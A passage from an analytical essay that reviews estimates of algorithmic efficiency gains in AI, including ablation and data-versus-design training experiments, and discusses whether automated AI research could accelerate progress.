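L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. They assumed that better methods have the same effect as extra parameters and extra data, and that both effects grow at a steady rate. They then estimated the growth rates that best fit the losses of real models. Because training compute is proportional to N times D, the two effects multiply. For example, if better methods double the effective parameters every 24 months and the effective data every 12, then after 24 months they have the same effect as eight times the compute, so the compute needed to reach a given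 loss halves every 8 months.

*Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) describes the trade-off. The threshold method gives different answers at different thresholds. Fitting an equation averages over them, but it needs a lot of data and assumes a particular scaling law, which is unlikely to be exactly right.

### Images and text, 2012 to 2023

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) used AlexNet's accuracy at recognising images as its threshold. AlexNet, from 2012, took 90 passes through the training images. EfficientNet, from 2019, matched it after 4 passes and needed about half as many operations for each pass, so it used 44 times less compute in total. Over seven years, that is a saving of about 1.7-fold a year, with the compute required halving roughly every 16 months.

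Small choices affected the total. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 passes through the training data, and if training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. The annual factor is less sensitive to such choices, because a 30-fold gain over seven years is still a factor of 1.6 per year.

Hernandez and Brown credited the gain mainly to sparser connections, shortcuts between layers, rescaling of the signals inside the network, automated search for designs, and better choices of network size. All of these were refinements of neural networks, which fits Kuhn's description of normal science. But Hernandez and Brown also found that the transformer, introduced three years later, matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute. Large savings can therefore come from replacing existing ideas as well as from refining them.

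Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues compared the losses of 231 language models, published from 2012 to 2023, on standard collections of text. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95 per cent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a 2.7-fold reduction each year (1.8 to 6.3).

The same paper is the source of a much-quoted 22,000-fold figure, which comes from extending a trend of about threefold a year over the nine years from 2014 to 2023. The figure is best read as an extrapolation, since no comparison in the data showed a saving of even 10,000-fold. In small training experiments, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured a saving of only about 7.9-fold.

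Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues also compared the rate of progress before and after a cutoff year, trying each year from 2016 to 2020. If the field had stalled once it settled on the transformer, progress should have been slower in the later period. It was faster for every cutoff, though the difference was pronounced only for 2017. They caution that they had too little data to detect modest changes, so this is weak evidence against a slowdown.

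### Faster estimates from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies measure what models can do instead of how well they predict text. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score. They then assumed that

C = k ln F + b

where C is the score, F is the training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models from the same family, which share a training recipe but differ in compute. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or nearly six.

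A small error in k changes the estimate a lot, because k is in the exponent. Estimating k from Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold reduction in compute each year, while Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold, and each family has only four models. Ho, Denain and colleagues also tried the threshold method on ten narrow bands of capability. The median was tenfold a year, but individual bands ranged from twofold to 400-fold. Fitting capability to compute and release date gave twentyfold. Estimating k from all models together gave 3.5-fold, which is probably too low. Newer models tend to have better methods as well as more compute, so that approach attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute.

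Scher applied the threshold method to models from 2023 to 2025, using a different index that averages ten benchmarks. The median saving across thresholds was 16-fold a year. The weighted average was 57-fold, which Scher rounds to 60, but it depends heavily on one threshold where the fitted line implied a saving of almost 30,000-fold a year. Leaving that threshold out lowers the weighted average to about 25-fold and hardly changes the median, so the median is the safer figure. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

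In February 2026 Anson Ho, the lead author of both papers above, reviewed this work in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter from Epoch AI. Ho's best guess is that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50, but Ho warns that this guess might change from one day to the next. The review also lists another statistical estimate, from 2025, of only threefold a year.

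| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly saving | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 8.4 months |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, by model family | Combined benchmarks | 6-fold | 4.6 months |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, by capability band | Combined benchmarks | 10-fold | 3.6 months |
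| Scher, median | Combined benchmarks, 2023–2025 | 16-fold | 3 months |
| Scher, weighted average | Combined benchmarks, 2023–2025 | 57-fold | 2.1 months |
| Ho's review | Best guess for all training | 10-fold | 3.6 months |

Part of the apparent acceleration in the table comes from counting more kinds of improvement. The older language estimate covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, while the newer ones also include some of the gains from later training.

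### Catching up and moving ahead

Scher distinguishes catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is how quickly a level of capability becomes cheaper to reach after someone has first reached it. Frontier progress is how much better methods help developers reach new levels of capability. Measuring frontier progress would require knowing how much compute the old methods would have needed to match a new model. Nobody runs that experiment, because it would mean spending a lot of money on an obsolete design.

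Catch-up can be the faster of the two because latecomers learn from the leader that the goal is achievable, and often roughly how to achieve it. They can also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's BERT that kept 97 per cent of its performance for 3 per cent of the training compute. By the usual accounting, this is a 33-fold reduction in compute. However, DistilBERT could not have existed without BERT, and the two together took 103 per cent of the compute that BERT took alone. Distillation reduces the compute needed for abilities that models already have, but does little to produce new ones.

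Catch-up figures can also understate progress. Hernandez and Brown point out that a breakthrough often saves the most compute when it first makes something possible. They suggest that matching AlphaGo at the board game Go by scaling up an earlier game-playing program could easily have taken a thousand times more compute. A catch-up estimate misses this saving because it covers only the later systems that matched AlphaGo with less compute. It therefore leaves out the kind of event that Narayanan and Kapoor would want to count, a new idea displacing an old one.

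The threshold estimates, including Scher's, therefore mostly measure how fast abilities spread to developers with less compute. Arguments about AI improving itself depend on progress at the frontier. The family-based estimate of sixfold is probably a better guide to that progress, although it is based on only 12 models.

### How wrong the figures could be

OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4. The two models performed similarly, but GPT-5 used about a fifth of the training compute. The companies had been using different methods all along, so the difference doesn't measure one month of progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues note that treating it that way would imply that the compute required falls by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, each year.

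Parker Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, makes a more general objection based on such differences. The equation in the 2024 language study assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods in any given year. This biases the estimates if laboratories with better methods choose different amounts of data. Suppose that one laboratory has excellent methods and builds a leading model from a modest dataset, while a weaker rival needs ten times as much data to match it. The extra data looks almost useless, so an analyst who sees models improving over the years will give too little credit to growing datasets and too much to better methods. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the error goes the other way.

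Whitfill simulated two cases, each with a true rate of progress of 45 per cent a year. The estimated rate was 93 per cent when better methods were paired with less data, and 16.5 per cent when they were paired with more.

There is some evidence that the language study overestimated the rate of progress. Controlled experiments put β, the exponent that describes how much extra data helps, at about 0.37, whereas Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated about 0.04. Their equation divides by β to get the rate of progress, so a β nine times too small could make the rate nine times too high. Because this is an exponential growth rate, correcting a ninefold error would reduce a threefold annual saving to 13 per cent a year and lengthen the halving time from under 8 months to almost 6 years.

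Whitfill calls this a first pass and accepts that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Progress that slow is also hard to reconcile with simple comparisons. Ho cites gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 OpenAI model that took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scored far higher on a broad test of knowledge. Ho calculates that this amounts to a two- to fivefold saving in compute each year. Hernandez and Brown trained most of their networks themselves, so their estimate of 1.7-fold a year for images does not depend on the disputed assumption. Whitfill's objection is a good reason to distrust any exact figure from a fitted equation, but it gives little reason to think that methods have not improved.

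Developers might also tune their models to benchmarks, which would inflate the newer estimates. Ho, Denain and colleagues checked this by scoring models separately on benchmarks that leading companies report and on ones they don't. Scores were higher on the reported benchmarks by about two months' worth of progress, a gap that could easily be chance. The test could miss tuning that helps with exam-like questions in general, but it makes tuning to the reported benchmarks an unlikely explanation for most of the gains.

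Missing compute is harder to dismiss. After pre-training, developers train models further on human feedback and on problems with checkable answers. They seldom disclose how much compute this post-training takes, and most estimates leave it out. Scher believes it was under 10 per cent of pre-training compute for the vast majority of the models studied, with Grok 4 as an exception. But the share appears to be growing. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. If an analyst counts only pre-training compute, gains from extra post-training compute look like gains from better methods.

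Developers can also shift compute from training to use. The Qwen model that needed a tenth of the training compute was more expensive to run than its predecessor because it wrote out much longer reasoning before answering. Some of its fortyfold annual saving is therefore a cost that Alibaba passed on to users.

### What the residual contains

All of these figures are residuals. Analysts measure how much models improved, subtract what they think extra compute explains, and call the rest algorithmic or software progress. The rest includes new architectures, but also cleaner data, distillation, better settings and any compute the analysts failed to count.

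Ho illustrates the problem with GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, language models released almost six years apart. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the later model should be nearly a million times more efficient. Yet both are transformers, and Ho doubts that differences in their design could explain such a large gain, suspecting that most of it comes from better data. Developers once trained models on barely filtered web pages, and now spend billions of dollars on expert-written examples, practice problems and text generated by other models. The 2024 study had already noted that its method could not separate better data from better use of the same data.

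Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on AI safety, tried to divide up the residual in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, which is a 600-fold reduction. Byrnes suggests this breakdown:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
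|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning methods, such as changes to the architecture | 5 |
| Software tuned to the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |
| All four multiplied together | 600 |

If this is right, everything except hardware made training 100 times cheaper, a 1.9-fold improvement per year, of which better learning methods contributed only 1.26-fold. Byrnes thinks such methods have improved efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, apart from the transformer and the correction of an early mistake about how large to make it. A field with that record could fit Narayanan and Kapoor's description quite well, even if the headline figure were tenfold a year.

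The breakdown is a guess, however. Byrnes chose factors that seemed plausible and multiplied to the right total, and admits having no experience training language models. The breakdown also leaves out changes that are hard to express as efficiency, such as training models to reason at length before they answer. Ho's review credits early reasoning models with a roughly tenfold gain on some science and mathematics benchmarks. The residual can show that something other than counted compute made models better, but not whether reasoning training was a new central idea or a refinement of an old one.

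### More researchers for the same progress

Steady improvement can hide falling productivity, as with the transistors on a chip. Suppose a field has 100 researchers in its first year and doubles in size every year, while the compute needed for a given result halves every year. The first halving takes 100 researcher-years and the fifth takes 1,600, so each researcher in the fifth year achieves a sixteenth as much as one in the first.

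Something like this has probably happened in AI. Hernandez and Brown noted that private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and thought the extra money had probably helped sustain the pace they measured. If research effort grew roughly as fast as ICLR submissions, which rose 24-fold from 2017 to 2025, efficiency would have had to improve much faster in 2025 than in 2017 for the average project to contribute as much as before.

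*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains why such a decline is to be expected. Researchers can find each idea only once, and they have already used up some of the easiest gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

Economists summarise the relationship in a number called the returns to software research, r. They assume that efficiency is proportional to cumulative research effort raised to the power r, so that doubling all the research ever done multiplies efficiency by 2^r. One can estimate it as

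r = ln(growth in efficiency) / ln(growth in cumulative effort)

If efficiency triples in a year while cumulative effort doubles, r is ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6. If effort quadruples instead, r is about 0.8. The same threefold gain can therefore indicate high or low returns, depending on how much effort grew.

If AI systems did all the research, whether r is above or below 1 could determine whether progress speeds up or slows down. Suppose that doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers a company can run on its existing chips. If r is 2, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.4 times as much work as the last, but twice as many researchers are available, so it takes only 0.7 times as long and progress keeps accelerating. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 2.7 times as much work and about 1.35 times as long, so progress slows down. Each doubling takes more work than the last in both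 cases, but when r is above 1, the number of researchers grows faster than the work required.

According to Ho, published estimates of r are very uncertain and fall on both sides of 1. Some assume that efficiency improves threefold a year. Assuming a tenfold improvement instead would roughly double r, provided progress was that fast throughout the period and the figures for research effort stayed the same.

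But the estimates may also be too high. Some methods save more compute the larger the model, so part of the measured progress came from companies training bigger models, not from further research. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that the halving time for text prediction would have been about 13 months instead of 7 if training compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Ho weighs both corrections and concludes that runaway self-improvement is less likely than it had seemed, though still possible.

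Analysts also disagree about what to count as effort. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) mentions an analysis that measured effort in dollars, which combines staff and equipment. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats labour and the compute used for experiments as separate inputs. The distinction matters if researchers cannot make up for a shortage of chips by thinking harder. Computation has physical limits, so r must eventually fall below 1 even if it is above 1 today. Nobody knows how far away those limits are.

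*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* has one term for ideas becoming harder to find and another for researchers duplicating each other's work, but either can produce the same efficiency trend and the same estimate of r. Llion Jones's complaint that three or four groups are usually working on nearly the same thing is about duplication. If Jones is right, the field could get more from the same effort by spreading out, but spreading out within the same set of methods would help much less if the easy ideas are gone.

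## Training experiments that trace where the gains came from

Estimates based on released models don't separate the causes of improvement. Researchers can do so by training models themselves, some with old methods and some with recent ones, and comparing how much compute each needs to reach the same performance. Few groups outside the largest companies can afford to do this with big models, so the published experiments use small ones. These experiments suggest that refinements to the transformer have saved surprisingly little compute since 2017, and that larger training runs and better data explain more of the measured progress.

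### Putting the old parts back

The most detailed attempt to trace the gains is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson and colleagues, most of them at MIT, published in November 2025 and revised a year later. They investigated which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study of language models had extrapolated.

The basic method in these experiments is ablation. An experimenter takes a complete modern system, replaces one part with its older equivalent, and trains the altered model from scratch. If the altered model needs twice as much compute as the original to reach the same loss, the newer part accounts for a twofold gain in compute efficiency.

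Gundlach and colleagues did this with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, about a seventeenth as many as AlexNet had in 2012. They compared the versions at a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach. Models with that loss are very weak, typically giving the correct next token a probability of only about 0.5 per cent.

Most of the newer parts made little difference. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from changing where in each layer the model rescales its signals. Rotary encoding, a newer way of encoding word order, gave a 1.44-fold gain, and a newer activation function, which shapes the output of each artificial neuron, gave a 1.17-fold gain. Newer schedules for adjusting the parameters gave less than 5 per cent.

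The combined savings were smaller than the usual assumption that such gains multiply would predict. The researchers put four old parts back at once, which gave a "Retro Transformer" close to the 2017 original. The modern version needed 1.33 times less compute than the retro version, while the separate results implied 3.55 times less. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the recurrent design that transformers replaced. The measured saving was 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold saving predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

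Their explanation is that parts of a system depend on each other. A modern car with a Ford Model T engine might run worse than a Model T, because its other parts don't suit that engine. A test that swaps one part at a time therefore overstates each part's contribution.

The size of this effect is uncertain because it depends on how the training runs are compared. The 1.33-fold figure comes from curves fitted to many runs. Comparing individual runs instead gives the modern transformer a 2.7-fold advantage over the retro one, much closer to the prediction. By either measure, though, the refinements tested add up to a factor in the low single digits.

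They also noticed that papers introducing a method tend to report larger gains than later papers that test it alongside others. This helps explain how AI researchers can report so many improvements while the field improves so little. Ten papers that each report a 1.2-fold saving would together imply a saving of about sixfold, but the real total could be much smaller.

### An advantage that grows with compute

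A single number cannot describe an improvement if its value depends on the size of the model. Gundlach and colleagues therefore define a compute-equivalent gain function, f. Suppose that an old method reaches some level of performance with compute C. If a new method reaches the same level with

C / f(C)

then f(C) is the gain at that amount of compute. If f is 3 everywhere, the new method always saves the same proportion. If f rises with C, the method is a scale-dependent improvement, which saves a larger proportion in larger training runs.

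To find out which kind they were dealing with, they trained LSTMs, retro transformers and modern transformers in a range of sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to between 20 and 30 million. For each design they fitted a scaling law of the form

L = 1.9 + a · C⁻ᵇ

Here 1.9 is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and b sets how quickly the rest falls as compute increases. The value of b was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

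The two transformers therefore improve at nearly the same rate, and the refinements made since 2017 help about as much in a large run as in a small one. The LSTM improves more slowly, so it falls further behind in larger runs. The modern transformer needs 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3 and, based on the fitted curves, roughly 25 times less to reach 4.4. Its advantage a little more than doubles with each tenfold increase in compute.

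They identify one other scale-dependent improvement, a correction to how developers divided their compute. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any extra compute for larger models. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed with a model called Chinchilla that the amount of text should grow as fast as the model.

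Gundlach and colleagues used a formula, not training runs, to calculate how much compute the older rule wastes. By their calculation, the two rules work equally well at about 10¹⁹ FLOP, but the older one is less efficient by a factor of about 3.4 at 10²² FLOP and more than 7 at 10²³ FLOP.

They then extended all these results to roughly 10²² FLOP, the compute a notable model would have used in 2023 according to the trend they follow.

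| Change | Saving at 2023 compute | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Correcting the balance of model size and text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All the other changes they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |

Multiplying the three factors gives 3,386, close enough to the published total of 3,360 that rounding could explain the difference. Because the factors multiply, their shares are calculated from their logarithms, which add up. By this measure, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88 per cent of the total.

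The last row includes mixture-of-experts, a variant of the transformer in which only part of the network processes each token. Gundlach and colleagues did not test it, but took the figure of a twofold gain from other studies. A 2.6-fold gain over the six years after the transformer appeared is about 17 per cent a year. That is slow for a field whose number of papers was doubling in under two years, and it is some of the best evidence that refinements to the transformer have done little to improve efficiency.

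### How far to trust the extrapolation

The 3,360-fold total for 2023 depends on extrapolating the curves to four orders of magnitude more compute than the largest experiments used, which was about 10¹⁸ FLOP. An earlier version of the paper gave 6,930-fold for 2023, about twice the revised total, and 21,400-fold for 2025.

Gundlach and colleagues tested the result's sensitivity by making the difference in slope between the LSTM and the transformer 25 per cent larger or smaller, while keeping the losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP as measured. The total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of it in every case. The experiments therefore support the claim that the transformer's arrival mattered far more than later refinements, but they leave the size of the total gain very uncertain.

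Ho accepted much of this argument in the Epoch AI review, even though it reinterprets Ho's own estimate. Ho thought the earlier version gave real support to the idea that progress depends on scale, but called its extrapolation heroic and did not want to rely too much on one paper.

The list of inventions is also incomplete. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a critical comment posted online, objects that the experiments covered six of the more than 40 innovations the field has produced. One of the paper's authors replied that many of the innovations on that list came after 2023, outside the period the paper was trying to explain.

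Mixture-of-experts is the most serious gap, because its value may also grow with scale. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) describes more than 300 training runs in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts over ordinary transformers rose steadily with compute, to more than sevenfold for a model of 17.5 billion parameters. Replacing 2 with 7 in the calculation would raise the total to about 11,800-fold and lower the share of the two older changes from 88 to 76 per cent. However, part of the sevenfold gain comes from improvements made to mixture-of-experts after 2023.

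The experiments may also underestimate how well LSTMs can perform. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers well, and nobody made a comparable effort for LSTMs after most people abandoned them. Gundlach and colleagues lowered the loss of one of their LSTMs from 6.5 to 5.9 just by turning off dropout, a technique that earlier LSTM researchers had recommended. They acknowledge that a more thorough search for good settings might narrow the gap with transformers.

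They also used a plain LSTM of the kind available in 2012 and left out variants proposed since 2018. This is the right comparison for measuring how much the field gained by switching, but it doesn't show what recurrent networks might have become if a larger minority had kept working on them. As in Arthur's model of competing technologies, part of the winner's lead may come from the attention it received after it won.

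### Two rates of progress for the same models

Scale-dependent improvements make it hard to state a single rate of progress. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, one for each year. The method stays the same, but each model uses about 4.2 times as much compute as the last, matching the historical growth rate. How fast is efficiency improving across this series?

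The size of the gain depends on which older method is used for comparison. Suppose an LSTM would need 1,000 times as much compute to match the first model. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, and the researchers estimate that it rises by 63 per cent a year. For the comparison with a dense transformer, in which the whole network works on every token, they assume a constant twofold advantage.

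| Year | Extra compute an LSTM would need | Extra compute a dense transformer would need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000-fold | 2-fold |
| 2 | 1,630-fold | 2-fold |
| 3 | 2,657-fold | 2-fold |
| 4 | 4,331-fold | 2-fold |
| Growth per year | 63% | 0% |

Both columns are correct. The first shows how much a developer still using LSTMs would gain by switching to transformers, and that gain grows every year. The second shows that methods have not improved at all for a developer who already uses transformers.

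In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes makes the same point by imagining that everyone switches to transformers in 2018 and then changes nothing except the amount of compute. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM were ten times larger by 2025, analysts would record an extra tenfold improvement in algorithms, even though no algorithm had improved since 2018.

Measured progress can therefore be rapid even when a field has stalled so completely that it isn't making small refinements. One new idea, followed by ever larger training runs, is enough to produce an efficiency trend that rises for years. On this account, much of the trend for text prediction between 2012 and 2023 came from an idea from 2017 and a correction from 2022. If so, the AI Futures Project cannot use that trend to show that researchers kept finding important new ideas.

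But the same result offers an explanation other than herding for why everyone uses the transformer. If its advantage over the old design more than doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, then researchers with growing budgets had a stronger reason to choose it each year, whatever their colleagues were doing. We can't tell from this result how the transformer compares with designs that nobody has scaled up.

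The argument is also limited to cases where an analyst's data span the change from one design to another, or where the analyst fits one steady rate of improvement to models of very different sizes. It cannot explain Scher's median estimate of a 16-fold saving in compute a year, which compares models from 2023 to 2025 that reached the same score. If those developers had changed only the amount of compute, a given score would have required as much of it in 2025 as in 2023, so something else must have improved. Ho similarly observed in February 2026 that capabilities had risen over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely explanation.

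### Recipes against datasets

Gundlach and colleagues could not measure the effect of better data, because they compared models by their loss on a single collection of text. In September 2026, two other researchers published an experiment that compared the effects of model design and data.

The experiments used one public recipe for building a model and one public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. A recipe included the architecture, the rule for adjusting parameters, the starting values and the training schedule. The oldest recipe came from GPT-2 and the newest from OLMo 2, an openly documented model. The oldest text collection, OpenWebText, contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The newest, Ultra-FineWeb, came from a far larger sweep of the web, and a program trained to pick the pages most likely to improve a model selected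 its contents.

They trained all 49 combinations with the same compute, 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and ran further tests at 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Loss is not comparable between models trained on different text, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, or 1.51-fold a year. Replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 recipe reduced it 3.7-fold, or 1.24-fold a year.

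If the two savings multiplied, a developer who adopted both would need about 44 times less compute. When the researchers measured the combined saving, they found it was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, which is about a third of the expected factor.

This seems to conflict with their view that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent. They based that view on the scores of the 49 combinations, where adding one effect for the recipe and another for the data accounted for 88 per cent of the variation. But that result describes test scores at a single budget, with one training run per combination, and doesn't guarantee that savings in compute will multiply. One possible reason for the shortfall is that very small models score close to chance on multiple-choice questions, which makes the benefit of a better recipe or dataset hard to detect.

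Both experiments thus give reason for caution about adding up improvements one by one. In both, the transformer's refinements brought only modest gains in small models, although the experiments cover different years and use different measures. The figure of 1.57-fold a year is well below the threefold to tenfold savings that analysts estimate from released models. Some of the difference must come from what the experiment left out, including post-training, text written by experts or by other models, and improvements that only help at larger scale.

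The 12-fold gain from data depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Models trained on The Pile, a collection from 2020, did much worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText. The Pile was more varied, with scientific papers, computer code, patents and legal opinions, but the benchmarks mostly tested ordinary English. On a programming test, The Pile might have done better. Part of the gain may therefore reflect how well the newer web text suited these benchmarks.

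The researchers also tuned the recipes differently. They searched for good learning rates for most of them, but for OLMo 2, the newest, they used settings that its developers had already worked out for small models. The learning rate controls how much the parameters change at each step. This difference in tuning may have made OLMo 2 look better than it should have, in which case the true gain from model design was even smaller.

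### What a small model cannot show about model research

The two researchers think model research contributed mainly by making larger training runs possible, rather than by making each run cheaper, and they warn against concluding that it hardly mattered. As models grow, the updates to their parameters may become extremely large or shrink to nothing, memory may run out, and thousands of chips may spend much of their time waiting for each other. Much of model research has gone into removing these obstacles, which barely affect a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP.

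FlashAttention calculates exactly the same attention as before, but moves data around the chip more efficiently. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) found that it cut the training time of a small model from 484 to 320 minutes. An economist would call that a large productivity gain, but its compute-equivalent gain was 1.00, meaning no improvement, because that measure counts arithmetic operations and their number stayed the same.

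This caution weakens the case that small efficiency gains mean research has stalled. It does less to rebut Narayanan and Kapoor, because making a design work at a thousand times the scale can take great ingenuity and still be what Kuhn called normal science.

### Data as the missing ingredient

A year before the grid experiment, Beren Millidge (2025) argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that forecasters were crediting algorithms with gains that came from better data. Millidge's main example compares Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, with Qwen3, which Alibaba released in 2025. Millidge says the two have practically identical architectures and training methods, and that Qwen3 performs far better because its developers used more data and matched it much more closely to the abilities that people test.

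Millidge compares this to the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores over the twentieth century, which many researchers attribute to changes in schooling and surroundings rather than in inborn ability. Llama 2 was trained on more or less random web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on huge numbers of artificial mathematics problems, programming exercises and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 could probably answer more questions about obscure internet forums of 2008, but nobody tests models on that subject.

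Millidge admits that the essay presents little detailed evidence. But it proposes a test, which is to train old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. Millidge confidently predicted that the data would matter more than the design. The grid experiment was close to this test, and its results matched the prediction.

The grid experiment supports the bet more strongly than the reasoning behind it. Millidge emphasised artificial text and material that companies pay experts to write, but the experiment used neither. Most of its collections were different selections from the same archive of the public web, so it showed that choosing web pages more carefully helps a great deal in small models.

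That gain may not last as models grow. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and made five filtered versions of it. They trained models of different sizes on each version, repeating the text many times where necessary. Small models did best on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better on the unfiltered sample, which included spam. Large models could even learn from documents whose words the researchers had shuffled.

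The value of a filter also depends on scale, but it shrinks as training runs grow. Mohri and colleagues estimate that using the whole archive unfiltered might become the best choice at about 10³⁰ FLOP, roughly ten thousand times the size of today's largest training runs. Until then, companies still have reason to select their data. The main lesson is that a 12-fold gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP may not hold at every scale.

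A disagreement over older models shows how hard it is to separate the effects of data and design without an experiment. The critic of the MIT experiments pointed out in the same comment that Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, used about a tenth of the compute of two openly documented model families from 2023 but matched them on a test of everyday reasoning. The critic saw no obvious reason in the published methods. Byrnes suggested in reply that the reason was Gopher's training data, which included about twenty times as much text from books. Better-tuned settings could also explain the gap, and the published record does not show which explanation is right.

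If data has driven most recent gains, fast efficiency growth is weak evidence that AI's central methods are being replaced. Millidge thinks core training methods and architectures stayed essentially unchanged from 2022 to 2024, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But Millidge saw signs in 2025 that algorithms were beginning to matter more, especially in reinforcement learning, where a model improves by attempting problems with checkable answers.

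Work on training data also produces research ideas, such as training a program to judge which pages will help a model, or having one model write lessons for another. These ideas add to the variety of AI research, but studies that count only architectures leave them out.

### Ideas that pay only at scale

An improvement that grows with scale may look useless in a small experiment. Suppose a new design is half as efficient as the transformer at 10¹⁸ FLOP, but its relative efficiency doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. It would match the transformer at 10¹⁹ FLOP, be twice as efficient at 10²⁰ and 64 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A university group with only 10¹⁸ FLOP of compute would find the design worse and drop it.

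As in Hooker's hardware lottery, each small group would be following its own evidence, yet together they would miss a better design.

Sanderson and colleagues tried to observe this pattern directly. They trained models based on GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, and added various techniques to each. They measured a technique's effect by dividing the number of training steps the unmodified model needed to reach a given loss by the number the modified model needed. A figure below 1 means the technique made training less efficient.

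| Technique | Gain in the smaller model | Gain in the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Multi-query attention lets parts of the attention calculation share their keys and values, and sparse attention compares each token with only some of the others. Both harmed the smaller model but did almost no harm to the larger one. Sanderson and colleagues classify these two techniques as compute-dependent, meaning they help mainly at large scale, and the other techniques as compute-independent.

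The results support this division only loosely. The combined gain from the supposedly scale-independent techniques fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, so they appear to depend on scale too, but in the other direction. The figures for sparse attention on the larger model also seem inconsistent. The model finished with a loss of 3.42, compared with 3.54 for the unmodified version, yet the reported gain is 0.96. A technique that ends up ahead must have reached the other model's loss in no more steps, so by the paper's own definition its gain should be at least 1. Even without this problem, two sizes would be too few to establish a trend. The experiment does show the danger of testing only small models, since anyone who had done so here would have rejected sparse attention.

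The correction to the balance between model size and amount of training text is a clearer case. At 10¹⁹ FLOP the better rule saves no compute, so no experiment of that size could have shown that it was worth adopting. Byrnes suggests that researchers did not find it until 2022 because the mistake hardly mattered before training runs became huge, and because exposing it required many expensive runs. If so, the delay had more to do with the cost of experiments than with deference.

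The transformer, by contrast, already beat the LSTM several-fold in tiny models, and its advantage grew with scale.

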